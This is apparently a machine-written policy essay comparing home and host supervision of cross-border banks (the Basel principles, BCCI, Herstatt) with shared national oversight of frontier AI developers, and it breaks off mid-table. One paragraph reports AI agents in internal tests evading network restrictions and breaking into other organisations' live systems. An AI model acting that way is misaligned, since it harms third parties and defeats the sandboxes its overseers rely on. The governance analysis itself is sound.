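# Sharing oversight of multinational AI developers: lessons from home and host supervision of cross-border banks

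## Home and host supervisors, and why AI developers raise the same question

Under home and host supervision, an authority in a bank's home country oversees the whole group, and authorities in the other countries where it operates oversee what it does on their territory. States share oversight this way because a bank can easily expand abroad, while a state cannot easily extend its authority beyond its borders. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also work across borders, and in 2026 several researchers and at least one developer pointed to bank supervision as a model for overseeing them. Most of that discussion concerns what an outside supervisor placed inside the company should have the power to see and do. Less attention has gone to how several countries might divide the oversight of one company, a problem bank supervisors have worked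 on for about fifty years.

### What a bank supervisor does

In much regulation, a legislature or agency sets rules in advance and someone later checks whether firms followed them. Supervision adds an official who keeps monitoring firms and can act on the findings. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills defines supervision as combining strong powers to gather information with discretion over how to respond. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview staff at every level and look at new products before they reach the market, and they can do so without a formal investigation. If something worries them, they may begin with informal advice and move up to formal orders.

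A capital rule, for example, might require a bank to fund a set share of its lending with shareholders' money, and the bank either meets that ratio or misses it. Even if the bank meets it comfortably, a supervisor can see that it has tripled its lending to property developers in a year and tell the board to slow down.

The Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), the minimum standard countries use to assess their own supervision, contain both elements. A supervisor can demand any information relevant to the bank's condition or risks from the bank and from any other company in the wider group. The bank must notify the supervisor before making substantive changes to its business. The supervisor may act on its own judgment that a practice is unsafe. Its options include restricting the bank's activities, refusing to approve new ones, halting payments to shareholders,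 replacing managers, and revoking the banking licence or recommending its revocation. It may hire outside experts, but it cannot outsource its responsibilities to them.

### One bank in three countries

Suppose a bank headquartered in Canada opens an office in Singapore and buys a small bank in Brazil. The Singapore office is a branch with no separate legal identity, so its depositors are creditors of the Canadian bank. The Brazilian bank is a subsidiary, a separate legal entity with its own capital, owned by the Canadian bank. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions is the home supervisor. The Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Central Bank of Brazil are host supervisors.

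Now suppose that all three offices lend to the same shipping company. Each loan looks modest in its own office's books, but together they could cause the bank to fail. The Core Principles make the home supervisor responsible for consolidated supervision, which means overseeing all of a group's risks together, wherever they arise. The home supervisor collects figures on capital and large exposures for the whole group, checks that head office can get all material information from its foreign branches and subsidiaries, and visits the foreign offices from time to time. If a foreign office hinders supervision of the group, the home supervisor can have it closed.

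Before Singapore or Brazil licenses a Canadian bank, its authorities establish that the Canadian supervisor has no objection and find out whether it practises consolidated supervision worldwide. The home supervisor can also forbid the bank to expand into a country whose laws would stop information from reaching it. Each supervisor therefore has to assess the other's work before the bank enters the host country. How they share the daily work afterwards depends largely on whether the office is a branch or a subsidiary, a division that dates back to the Basel Concordat, an agreement of the 1970s.

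### The Basel Committee and Core Principle 13

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which issues the Core Principles, consists of central banks and supervisory authorities. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel hosts its secretariat. The Committee's *Organisation and governance* page lists 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. The United States has four, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). China and the European Union have two each, and the EU's larger member states also have their own member institutions. Russia's central bank is still listed but has lost access to meetings.

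Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority, and its decisions, which it makes by consensus, have no legal force. Members commit to putting its standards into national law through their own rule-making by an agreed date, and to undergoing reviews of whether they have done so. A standard therefore applies to a bank in São Paulo only when Brazil has made it Brazilian law. The standards are minimums, so states may set stricter rules.

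Countries face some outside pressure to comply. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use the Core Principles to assess how well countries supervise their banks, according to the BIS's *Core principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), a short official summary. The Committee first issued the principles in 1997 and has updated them three times. The current 29 apply to every bank in every jurisdiction, including banks that operate only in their home country.

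Principle 13 deals with home and host supervisors. In the 2024 version it makes two demands. Home and host supervisors share information and cooperate, so that they can supervise the group and its parts effectively and handle a crisis. And supervisors hold the local operations of foreign banks to the same standards as domestic banks. The criteria beneath it fill this in:

- The home supervisor sets up a supervisory college, a standing group of the firm's home and host supervisors, for any bank with material cross-border operations.
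- Both sides exchange their views of the bank's material risks and soundness, usually under a memorandum of understanding or a confidentiality agreement.
- The home supervisor gets access to the bank's offices in the host country, and tells the host before it visits.
- A supervisor whose action rests on another's information, or will affect another's work, consults that supervisor first, "to the extent possible".
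- For banks whose size or risk warrants it, the home supervisor leads the planning for a crisis.

Principle 13 requires home and host supervisors to talk to each other, but the host has no vote on the home supervisor's decisions about the group, nor does the home supervisor have one on how the host treats the bank's local business.

### How an AI developer reaches users abroad

An AI developer needs much less than a bank does to enter a foreign market. It trains its model in one or a few data centres, often but not always in the country where it has its head office. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

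In the simplest arrangement, the model's weights stay on the developer's servers abroad. A user in Kenya types a question, the servers compute an answer, and only data crosses the border. The developer may have no staff, office or equipment in Kenya. Banking terms fit this arrangement badly, because branches and subsidiaries are both local establishments that need a local licence. A hospital may also use a model through its existing contract with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The developer's contract is then with the cloud company, which is the firm local officials know, rather than with the hospital.

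Developers and cloud companies also keep copies of model weights in foreign data centres, to shorten delays or to satisfy customers who want their data to stay in the country. This gives the host state something physical within its reach. Such a copy is a little like a bank branch, because it has no legal identity of its own. But it has no local manager to question and no capital to hold back, and anyone who steals it has the whole model.

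Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that these developers often cannot monitor how people use the model, and that users can remove its safeguards, frequently with little computing power. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, go further, arguing that once weights are public there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside. This is true of the copies already downloaded, but too strong for the developer, which still exists and is probably training its next model. Because no order to the developer can recall those copies, a supervisor has to do its work on such a model before release.

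A model can also affect people abroad before the developer has sold it to anyone. Developers use their models internally, often before release, a practice known as internal deployment. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, counts this among the least governed uses of AI, though it often involves the most capable versions. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 of its test transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the live systems of real organisations. Such incidents can affect organisations in any country.

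### Harm in one state, oversight in another

A model can therefore do damage in a country whose authorities could not see how the developer trained it, what its tests showed, or who decided to release it. Those authorities can investigate afterwards. The state where the developer trains its models and makes its decisions is much better placed to investigate beforehand, but it may lack the power or the motive to do so.

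The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, illustrates the lack of power. Mehta considers two federal bodies that might receive reports of AI incidents: the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. As of July 2026, neither had a mandate to require such reports or to take enforcement action based on them. California, New York and Illinois had passed transparency laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that it was time to move beyond transparency to binding regulation. In October, a draft federal bill from his company, still far from becoming law, came to light. It would have the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants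 AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Home governments' motives are harder to document. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments regulate AI companies that they also depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. Rivalry between states also favors leniency, and they report that Amodei has written that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. When a home government delays a release, its own company bears the cost, while part of the benefit goes to foreigners who have no vote there. Home states still have reason to care about the largest risks, because a severe accident would probably hurt them too. Their interests are likely to differ most from those of host states over harms that fall mainly abroad, such as those caused when safeguards fail in a language few people at home speak.

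Host states cannot simply apply Principle 13's rule of equal treatment to AI developers. The rule holds foreign banks to the standards a country already has for its domestic banks, but most countries have no frontier developer of their own and would be writing rules for foreign companies alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that Britain, one such host, must cover foreign firms in its frontier AI law, and that its government must balance extending its own reach against relying on others.

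### Whether to supervise AI developers at all

Home and host countries can share supervision of AI developers only if they have supervisors, and few exist. Wills argues for creating them because the technology changes too fast for fixed rules, companies know far more than governments do, and many of the gravest risks are still speculative. Supervision would let officials learn first and intervene later if they had to. The law would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials could then find out about a company's unannounced capabilities and internal deployment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, likewise want the law to regulate large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. Amodei prefers the analogy of the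 US aviation regulator, with technical testing of each model. The choice affects cross-border cooperation because a supervisor can share a test report with another country more easily than it can share knowledge of how a company runs itself.

Developers have so far accepted something weaker than supervision. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), and Amodei cited bank examiners as a precedent. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from the nonprofit METR had begun work with employee-like access by mid-October. A month earlier, the company had acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.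 Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar at the University of Wyoming, finds the comparison with banking inadequate. In remarks carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), she noted that examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business or change its management, and in extreme cases can close it, while the proposed evaluators can only investigate and report. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a bank does not pay its supervisor, but their own account mentions levies, so industry funding in itself can hardly be the problem. The important difference is that no single bank can stop paying an examiner it dislikes.

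The main objection to real supervision is that it gives officials wide discretion. They may use it arbitrarily, or they may be captured, growing so close to the industry that they hardly use it at all. Wills concedes both dangers and thinks capture is especially likely where companies can pay far more than the state. Bank supervisors still struggle with both. In June 2026 the US Government Accountability Office again criticised the FDIC for not requiring case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate, as Sanneh reported in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (2026). The FDIC has also moved to limit examiners' discretion with a new rule that narrows what they may criticise. Its chairman, Travis Hill, defended the rule as a way to focus oversight without weakening it, according to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*. In Switzerland, the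 supervisor FINMA failed for lack of either nerve or tools. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' account, it had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision is justified only where no other form of regulation would work and the stakes outweigh the risk of giving officials discretion. It concludes that frontier AI meets both conditions. The banking cases do not refute this, but they suggest that legal powers are the easier part of supervision to provide. A second country's supervisor might reduce the risk of regulatory capture, since it has fewer ties to the company and less to lose by asking awkward questions. But it would also be another office holding the developer's secrets, and Wills already considers a single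 supervisor a likely target for hackers.

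## Deciding which state is the home supervisor

Before several countries can share the oversight of a company, one of them has to be responsible for supervising all of it. Bank supervisors learned this from the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which operated in more than 60 countries without an effective home supervisor. They closed it in July 1991 over what British ministers called the largest fraud in banking history, and a year later they agreed on four minimum standards for supervising international banks. The same standards are a reasonable test for a state that wants other countries to rely on its oversight of an AI developer, and the United States would probably fail it with the powers it had in late 2026.

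### BCCI and its three possible homes

BCCI had a holding company in Luxembourg with two main banks beneath it. BCCI SA, a Luxembourg company, had 47 branches in 13 countries, including Britain. BCCI Overseas, a Cayman Islands company, had 63 branches in 28 countries. Other subsidiaries and affiliates ran a further 255 offices. Anthony Nelson, a British Treasury minister, gave these figures to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1992). He added that the group did little business in either Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands. Its senior managers worked in London.

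All three authorities left supervision to someone else. Luxembourg's authority said that 98 per cent of the group's activities fell outside its jurisdiction. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks it licensed. The Bank of England, then Britain's bank supervisor, regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and the other two authorities as its lead regulators. For years BCCI also used two audit firms, one for each main bank, so no outsider could check the group's accounts as a whole. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate subcommittee's report on the affair, concludes that BCCI's founders designed the structure to avoid regulation.

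The weakness was visible by the 1970s, when John Heimann, then New York State's chief bank regulator, looked into a young man of modest means who had applied to take over a New York bank with BCCI's backing. Heimann found that BCCI had no central regulator, two auditors and no consolidated accounts, and he stopped the application without needing evidence of fraud. BCCI later secretly bought American banks through front men.

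The Bank of England distrusted BCCI too, but did not want to take charge of supervising it. It blocked new branches in 1978 and refused BCCI full status in 1980. In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI set up a separate British company, which would have allowed the Bank of England to become lead regulator, but the Bank discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, an executive director of the Bank, later explained, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." That December the Bank's examiners spent a week in BCCI's London offices. One of them reported that BCCI's real head office occupied six floors of a building in Leadenhall Street, and that the Bank of England was in effect its prime supervisor. The same memo proposed offering BCCI's British branches a better status if the group moved its central staff out of that building.

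Luxembourg then pressed for a college of supervisors, which it considered second best to consolidated supervision. The college formed in 1987 and first met in 1988, with Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland as its first members. At that meeting BCCI's managers and auditors discussed the bank's very large loans to a few borrowers, but the supervisors did not examine the loans in detail or ask for a timetable to reduce them. They considered inviting more countries, perhaps including the United States. Swaleh Naqvi, one of BCCI's top officials, objected that a larger college would be unmanageable and said he would prefer a single consolidated supervisor. He was right in principle, but *The Regulators* says he also had a motive to keep the Federal Reserve out, because it would have learned that BCCI had lent heavily against the shares of First American, a Washington bank BCCI secretly controlled.

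In the spring of 1989 the auditors, Price Waterhouse, told the college that some of the largest borrowers were not paying interest. Neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England asked for any specific action. The college did let its members see more of BCCI than they had separately. Nelson told the Commons that the scale of the fraud began to emerge only once supervisors were meeting and one firm was auditing the whole group. But none of the members accepted the job of acting on what they saw.

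In April 1990 Price Waterhouse reported to the Bank of England that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful". The government of Abu Dhabi agreed to put in $1.2 billion and guarantee the losses. With the Bank of England's approval, BCCI moved its headquarters, officers and records to Abu Dhabi, where American and British investigators later could not reach them. The Bank of England also withheld information from the Federal Reserve. *The Regulators* estimates that this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. The rescue plan would have turned BCCI into three banks, in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong.

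The Bank of England commissioned a formal investigation of BCCI in March 1991, and in late June Price Waterhouse reported fraud on a significant scale. Supervisors closed the bank on 5 July. The Bank of England describes the closure as a coordinated worldwide operation in which it obtained a court order in London against BCCI SA while authorities in Luxembourg and Grand Cayman took similar action. The Senate chapter gives more credit to Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, who was a few weeks from indicting BCCI. An indictment would have caused a run on the bank even if supervisors had not closed it.

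The British government asked a judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to review how British authorities had supervised BCCI. His October 1992 report, summarised by the government in Hansard (1992), found that the Bank of England had been slow to impose a suitable regime, had relied on Luxembourg for too long, and should have followed up the leads it received. He found no bad faith or cover-up. The Senate chapter is harsher and describes the Bank as an inadvertent partner to a cover-up. Both accounts blame BCCI's structure. Bingham thought the most important lesson was that the law should forbid banking groups from adopting structures that deny supervisors a clear view of the business. He also wanted European law to require a bank to have its place of incorporation and head office in the same member state.

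Nelson argued that the Bank's earlier decisions were reasonable at the time. In 1979, he said, BCCI was profitable, Luxembourg was not complaining and the auditors had not qualified their reports. But Heimann had already turned BCCI away because of its structure alone, which weakens this defence. In the same debate, according to Hansard, one MP read out Bingham's view that firm insistence on structural change as a condition of BCCI's licence might have prevented part of the fraud or exposed it much sooner.

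### The 1992 standards as an entry test

The Basel Committee, which then spelled its name Basle, already had principles for sharing supervision, but they were only recommendations. In July 1992 it restated some of them as standards that members expected each other to meet. The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) contains four:

- **Capable home supervision.** A home authority supervises every international bank on a consolidated basis. It receives figures on the worldwide business and satisfies itself that they are reliable. It can forbid corporate structures that hinder supervision, and it can stop the bank from opening in particular countries.
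- **Consent from both sides.** A bank may open a foreign establishment only if both the home and the host supervisor agree beforehand.
- **Access to information.** The home supervisor has the right to gather information from the bank's foreign establishments, by visiting them or by other means.
- **Host remedies.** A host that finds any of this lacking may restrict the bank or refuse it entry.

A host applies these standards to the foreign supervisor as well as to the bank. It looks at that supervisor's legal powers, its administrative practice and how past dealings with it have gone. It then checks that the two countries have an understanding about gathering information, that the home supervisor has consented to the expansion, and that it can carry out consolidated supervision in practice. *Proposed Criteria for Assessing the Home Supervisor's Capabilities*, a working document for such checks,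 starts with legal powers, including the power to exchange information with host supervisors. If a home supervisor falls short but is actively working to fill the gaps, the host can still count that in its favor.

If the home state does not supervise a bank adequately, the host should keep the bank out. The only alternative the standards allow is for the host to admit the bank under whatever restrictions it thinks prudent and take on the full supervision of the local establishments itself. It may not admit a poorly supervised bank and still rely on the home state, which is roughly what the Bank of England did with BCCI for nearly two decades.

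The Committee also addressed banks whose managers work somewhere unexpected. If the usual division of duties does not suit how a group is run, either authority must open talks about who should take the lead. An authority that does nothing accepts the usual division and its own duties under it. Under this rule, the Bank of England would have had to act on its examiner's memo about Leadenhall Street, rather than just hope that BCCI would move.

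National law made the test enforceable. The United States had already passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act in 1991. It bars a foreign bank from entering unless the bank is subject to consolidated supervision at home and agrees to give American supervisors the information they want. It also lets them examine the bank's American offices and end its business in the country if the bank acts illegally or unsafely. GAO's *International Banking*, a review by Congress's auditors, considered whether the Act could serve as a model for putting the Basel standards into national law. Besides keeping bad banks out, a rule like this probably gives good ones a reason to ask their own governments for better supervision.

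Critics doubted that it would be enough. *The Regulators* warned that the Act would exclude a bank with no supervisor but might admit one whose only supervisor was lax. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), an article in an American law journal, argued that the four standards barely improved matters and left gaps for banks to exploit. Supervisors did have trouble applying the standards, and a working group of the Basle Committee and offshore supervisors (1996) responded with 29 recommendations. The Basel Committee now marks the 1992 standards as superseded, but their main ideas survive in the Core Principles.

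### Where an AI developer's home is

Four facts could determine which state is an AI developer's home: where it is incorporated, where its managers work, where it trains its models, and where it stores the weights. AI developers have no equivalent of the Basel standards for ranking these facts, so the ranking that follows is an inference from the record of bank supervision.

Place of incorporation is the easiest criterion to check, and a court can use a company's registration to establish jurisdiction over it. But a developer can register almost anywhere for a small fee, and BCCI's charters in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands gave supervisors little information about who ran it.

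The seat of management is harder to define but more useful, because a supervisor needs to question the people who decide whether to train or release a model and read the documents they rely on. A workable definition would be the place where officials can find the people with authority to halt a training run. Management can move, as BCCI's did in 1990, so a developer should need its supervisor's consent before moving its management.

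Training takes place in large data centres that are hard to hide or move. The state where a data centre is located can inspect it and, in an emergency, cut off its power. But the developer may only be renting the machines, and its researchers may work on another continent. Local officials would then see the chips and the electricity bill, but not the test results or the discussions about whether to release a model. A state that competes for data centre investment also has a reason to promise lenient supervision.

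The location of the model weights is the worst basis for choosing a home supervisor. Developers keep copies in several countries, so one company would have several home supervisors at once. Location matters more for what a host state can do, since a state can seize or disconnect a copy on its own territory.

The table applies the criteria to an American developer, a Chinese developer, and an imaginary firm that is registered in Ireland, run from Toronto, and trains in a rented data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

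| Criterion | US developer | Chinese developer | Firm training in a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | United States | China, or an offshore holding company | Ireland |
| Seat of management | United States | China | Canada |
| Place of training | Mostly the United States | China, or rented data centres abroad | United Arab Emirates |
| Location of weights | United States, with copies abroad | China, with copies abroad; anywhere if published | United Arab Emirates, and wherever it serves customers |

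For most American developers, the first three criteria all point to the United States as the home state, as would any sensible rule. Google DeepMind is a harder case because it has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, a Californian company. Under the 1992 standards, a bank's home authority can differ from that of the larger group that owns it, and a host should know which one it is dealing with. By analogy, Britain would be the immediate home of DeepMind's work and the United States the home of the group.

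For Chinese developers, the place of incorporation can suggest the wrong home supervisor. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has its top company in the Cayman Islands, but few would expect the Cayman authorities to supervise it. Its seat of management suggests that China should. Under the 1992 standards, whether other states could rely on Chinese supervision would depend on China's legal powers, its supervisory practice, and an understanding with those states about information.

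Such an understanding between China and the United States looks remote. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests, and adds that Congress would not let a Chinese firm test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Thomas proposes that American cloud companies and resellers be allowed to offer a closed foreign model only after a US body has certified the version sold in the United States. This closely resembles the Basel alternative of admitting a bank and supervising only its local business. Thomas expects the restriction to work better for companies than for individuals, since a determined user will get around any block.

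The imaginary third firm most resembles BCCI. If Ireland, Canada and the Emirates each treated one of the others as the home state, all three could act lawfully while nobody supervised the company. Canada should be the home state because the firm is managed there. But Canada would need the right to gather information from the Emirati data centre, and the power to forbid training in any country that refused to allow this. Other states could also adopt Bingham's remedy by requiring the firm to move its registration to Canada before it sells to their citizens. The Emirates would remain a host state, but an unusually powerful one, because it could stop the training run.

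### What the United States can do as a home state

The United States would be the home supervisor for most frontier developers outside China, so its powers matter to nearly every host. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, sets out the main federal scheme. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that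 the order contained no specifics on safety testing.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has separate agreements with major developers, which are also voluntary. Under these agreements, it tests models before release for national security risks, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical ones, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The government has gone further than its formal powers suggest. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic disable a model, then lifted the controls after informal negotiations. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the administration was regularly preventing releases based on "unspecified criteria".

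The three state transparency laws bind developers, but ARI describes them as requiring developers to publish safety frameworks without ensuring that the frameworks are adequate. The laws' future is also uncertain. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, reported in June on a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws. In any case, a state could hardly supervise a developer's work in Singapore or exchange classified test results with the British government.

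A more ambitious plan would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas, who proposed an AI version in April, recounts that Google adopted the idea in June and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, did so in July. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a proposal for such a regulator, which would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal at the end of July. The SEC has long experience of overseeing bodies like FINRA, but it also ran the voluntary programme that covered Lehman Brothers.

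In Thomas's version, every developer above a computing threshold would have to join the body. Examiners would audit each developer's practices from data selection onwards, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. Independent governors would outnumber those from industry, and a government agency could veto the body's rules or impose its own. The body would need an act of Congress to gain full powers.

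ARI would prefer government examiners. Its plan includes a permanent team to examine each developer's safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Developers would report confidentially every quarter on how far they had automated their own research. Officials could halt a dangerous activity at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

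Congress had several other proposals before it in the second half of 2026:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before release, with daily fines for developers that do not comply, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes. In September they were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
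- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would also make government testing mandatory, but would leave incident reporting voluntary. Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*, reported on it in July as Warner prepared to introduce it. Senator Brian Schatz called in October for safety rules before something "horrifying" happens, in an interview with Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*.
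- Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September.
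- Another Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.
- Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October calls for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, as Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, reported.

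*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) suggests that on 4 December Democrats were still aiming to prevent AI's worst harms.

### Whether other states could rely on it

Suppose Brazil applied the 1992 test to the United States before letting an American developer sell its newest model to Brazilian hospitals. It would first ask whether any American authority receives reliable information about the whole company. Under the June order, developers choose whether to take part, and those that do offer access to a model, which is much less than a view of their internal deployment, security or foreign data centres. In September, ARI (2026) and dozens of other groups complained to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. If that is true, American officials could not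 honestly assure Brazil that they knew of all such incidents.

Brazil would also look for a supervisor whose consent the developer needs before expanding abroad. The June order creates no such supervisor. Export controls come closest, and they may give the US government more power to stop a foreign launch than many bank supervisors have. But they exist to protect American security, so Brazil would benefit only when its interests coincided with those of the United States.

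The 1992 standards allow a country to have more than one authority, so dividing the work among several agencies would not in itself count against the United States, but it is still a risk. In the BCCI case, the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, failed to pass on to the Federal Reserve information it had about the bank's use of front men. The June order involves the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency and the Commerce Department, so a foreign supervisor might reasonably be unsure which one to contact.

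The best argument for the United States is that the standards concern practical capability, and Washington has shown that it can stop a release when it wants to. FINMA's unused powers over Credit Suisse give this argument some support. But a host can rely on a home supervisor only if it knows roughly what that supervisor checks and when it will act, and it cannot learn this from "unspecified criteria". Proposals in Congress also don't fit easily under the exception for authorities that are actively building their capabilities. A generous host might give the United States a provisional pass for a year and list the powers it expects to see by then.

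Some of the proposals would come much closer to meeting the test than others. Mandatory testing would produce results that the United States could share, but it would cover individual models rather than the whole company. ARI's examiners would come closest to consolidated supervision. The supervisor Thomas proposes would also see a great deal, but the plan to split CAISI would give it model evaluation and leave international coordination in a standards agency. Host states would then be dealing with people who did not know the developers.

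If the United States fails as home supervisor, a host formally has the remedies of 1992, but they work less well for AI than for banks. If Brazil refused entry, it would lose the use of leading models, and few developers would change their conduct to win back one medium-sized market. The European Union, which has its own law for such models, has more influence. Supervising only the local business is also less effective for AI. Brazil can require a bank's local subsidiary to hold capital in Brazil, which protects Brazilian depositors even if the parent is badly run. With AI, it can test the version of a model that its hospitals use, but it would learn almost nothing from this about an unreleased model running inside the developer's offices in San Francisco. Hosts have no good substitute for a competent home supervisor in managing that risk.

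### When the developer publishes the weights

All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of its model. Once the developer publishes the weights, the home supervisor no longer has power over that model, though it still has power over the company.

Thomas would shift the burden to companies that deploy open-weight models in the United States. They would answer to the government supervisor, which would keep a register of models it had tested at public expense. A company could deploy only a registered model, and would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. This could work for a hospital or a bank, but a criminal would not register. Every country that wanted the same protection would also need its own testers or have to trust someone else's register.

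Publishing a model's weights is like opening a bank branch in every country on the same day without asking any of them. The 1992 rule that both home and host must consent cannot work here, because the weights will reach a host country even if it refuses. The home supervisor's decision before release is therefore the only official decision that can protect people everywhere. Other states could reasonably ask for a say in it, or at least for the test results and some notice. Google's white paper, as Thomas reports it, offers a long-term alternative in which each country tests its own firms' models and recognises other countries' approvals. For published weights, this recognition would be close to a formality, since a country that withheld it could punish local companies for using the model but could not keep the model out.

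## Dividing duties between home and host: branches, subsidiaries and the Icelandic banks

Even when a bank has a competent home supervisor, the home and host authorities have to decide which of them supervises what. Since 1975 they have divided the work largely by legal form. The home supervisor leads on a branch, which is part of the parent bank, and the host has more responsibility for a subsidiary, which is a separate company. In October 2008 this division left hundreds of thousands of British and Dutch savers dependent on an Icelandic guarantee fund that could not pay them. Several host states have since pushed foreign banks to set up local subsidiaries, and a state that hosts a foreign AI developer will have to consider whether it can ask for something similar.

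### Herstatt and the 1975 Concordat

On 26 June 1974 the West German supervisor withdrew the licence of Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on foreign exchange. Herstatt was only the country's 35th largest bank, but *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015) describes how its closure disrupted payments in several countries. The supervisor acted after German banks had shut for the day, while New York was still open. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks and never received the dollars due in return. *Bankhaus Herstatt Icon of Systemic Risk* (American Banker, 2011) puts the losses of banks from New York to Singapore at some $620 million.

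New York banks then held back their own payments until they had money in hand. From 1 July their clearing house let them recall a payment until the following morning, so a bank in London could no longer be sure of keeping money it had received. The merchant bank Schroders told the Bank of England that raising six-month deposits now took half a day instead of five minutes.

At the end of 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of large industrial countries, set up the Basel Committee in response to this and other disturbances. The Committee first met in February 1975 and by September had agreed on its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), which became known as the Concordat. The Committee's chairman did not publish the text until March 1981.

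The Concordat's basic aim was that no foreign office of a bank should escape supervision altogether. The Committee was responding to the fact that banks had spread abroad faster than their supervisors had. According to GAO's *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), American banks had 131 foreign branches in 1960 and nearly 800 in 1980. The Concordat did not address the narrower problem of payments across time zones, which was how Herstatt had hurt other banks. Central banks and the industry spent three decades building systems that settle both sides of a currency trade together to solve that problem.

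The Committee divided the work according to three things a supervisor watches. Solvency is a bank's ability to cover its debts in the long run. Liquidity is its ability to find cash for payments as they fall due. Foreign exchange positions are the amounts the bank stands to gain or lose when currencies move. The 1983 revision kept these categories but reassigned some of the duties.

| Duty | 1975 Concordat | 1983 revision |
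|---|---|---|
| Solvency of a branch | Essentially home | Primarily home, with general monitoring by the host |
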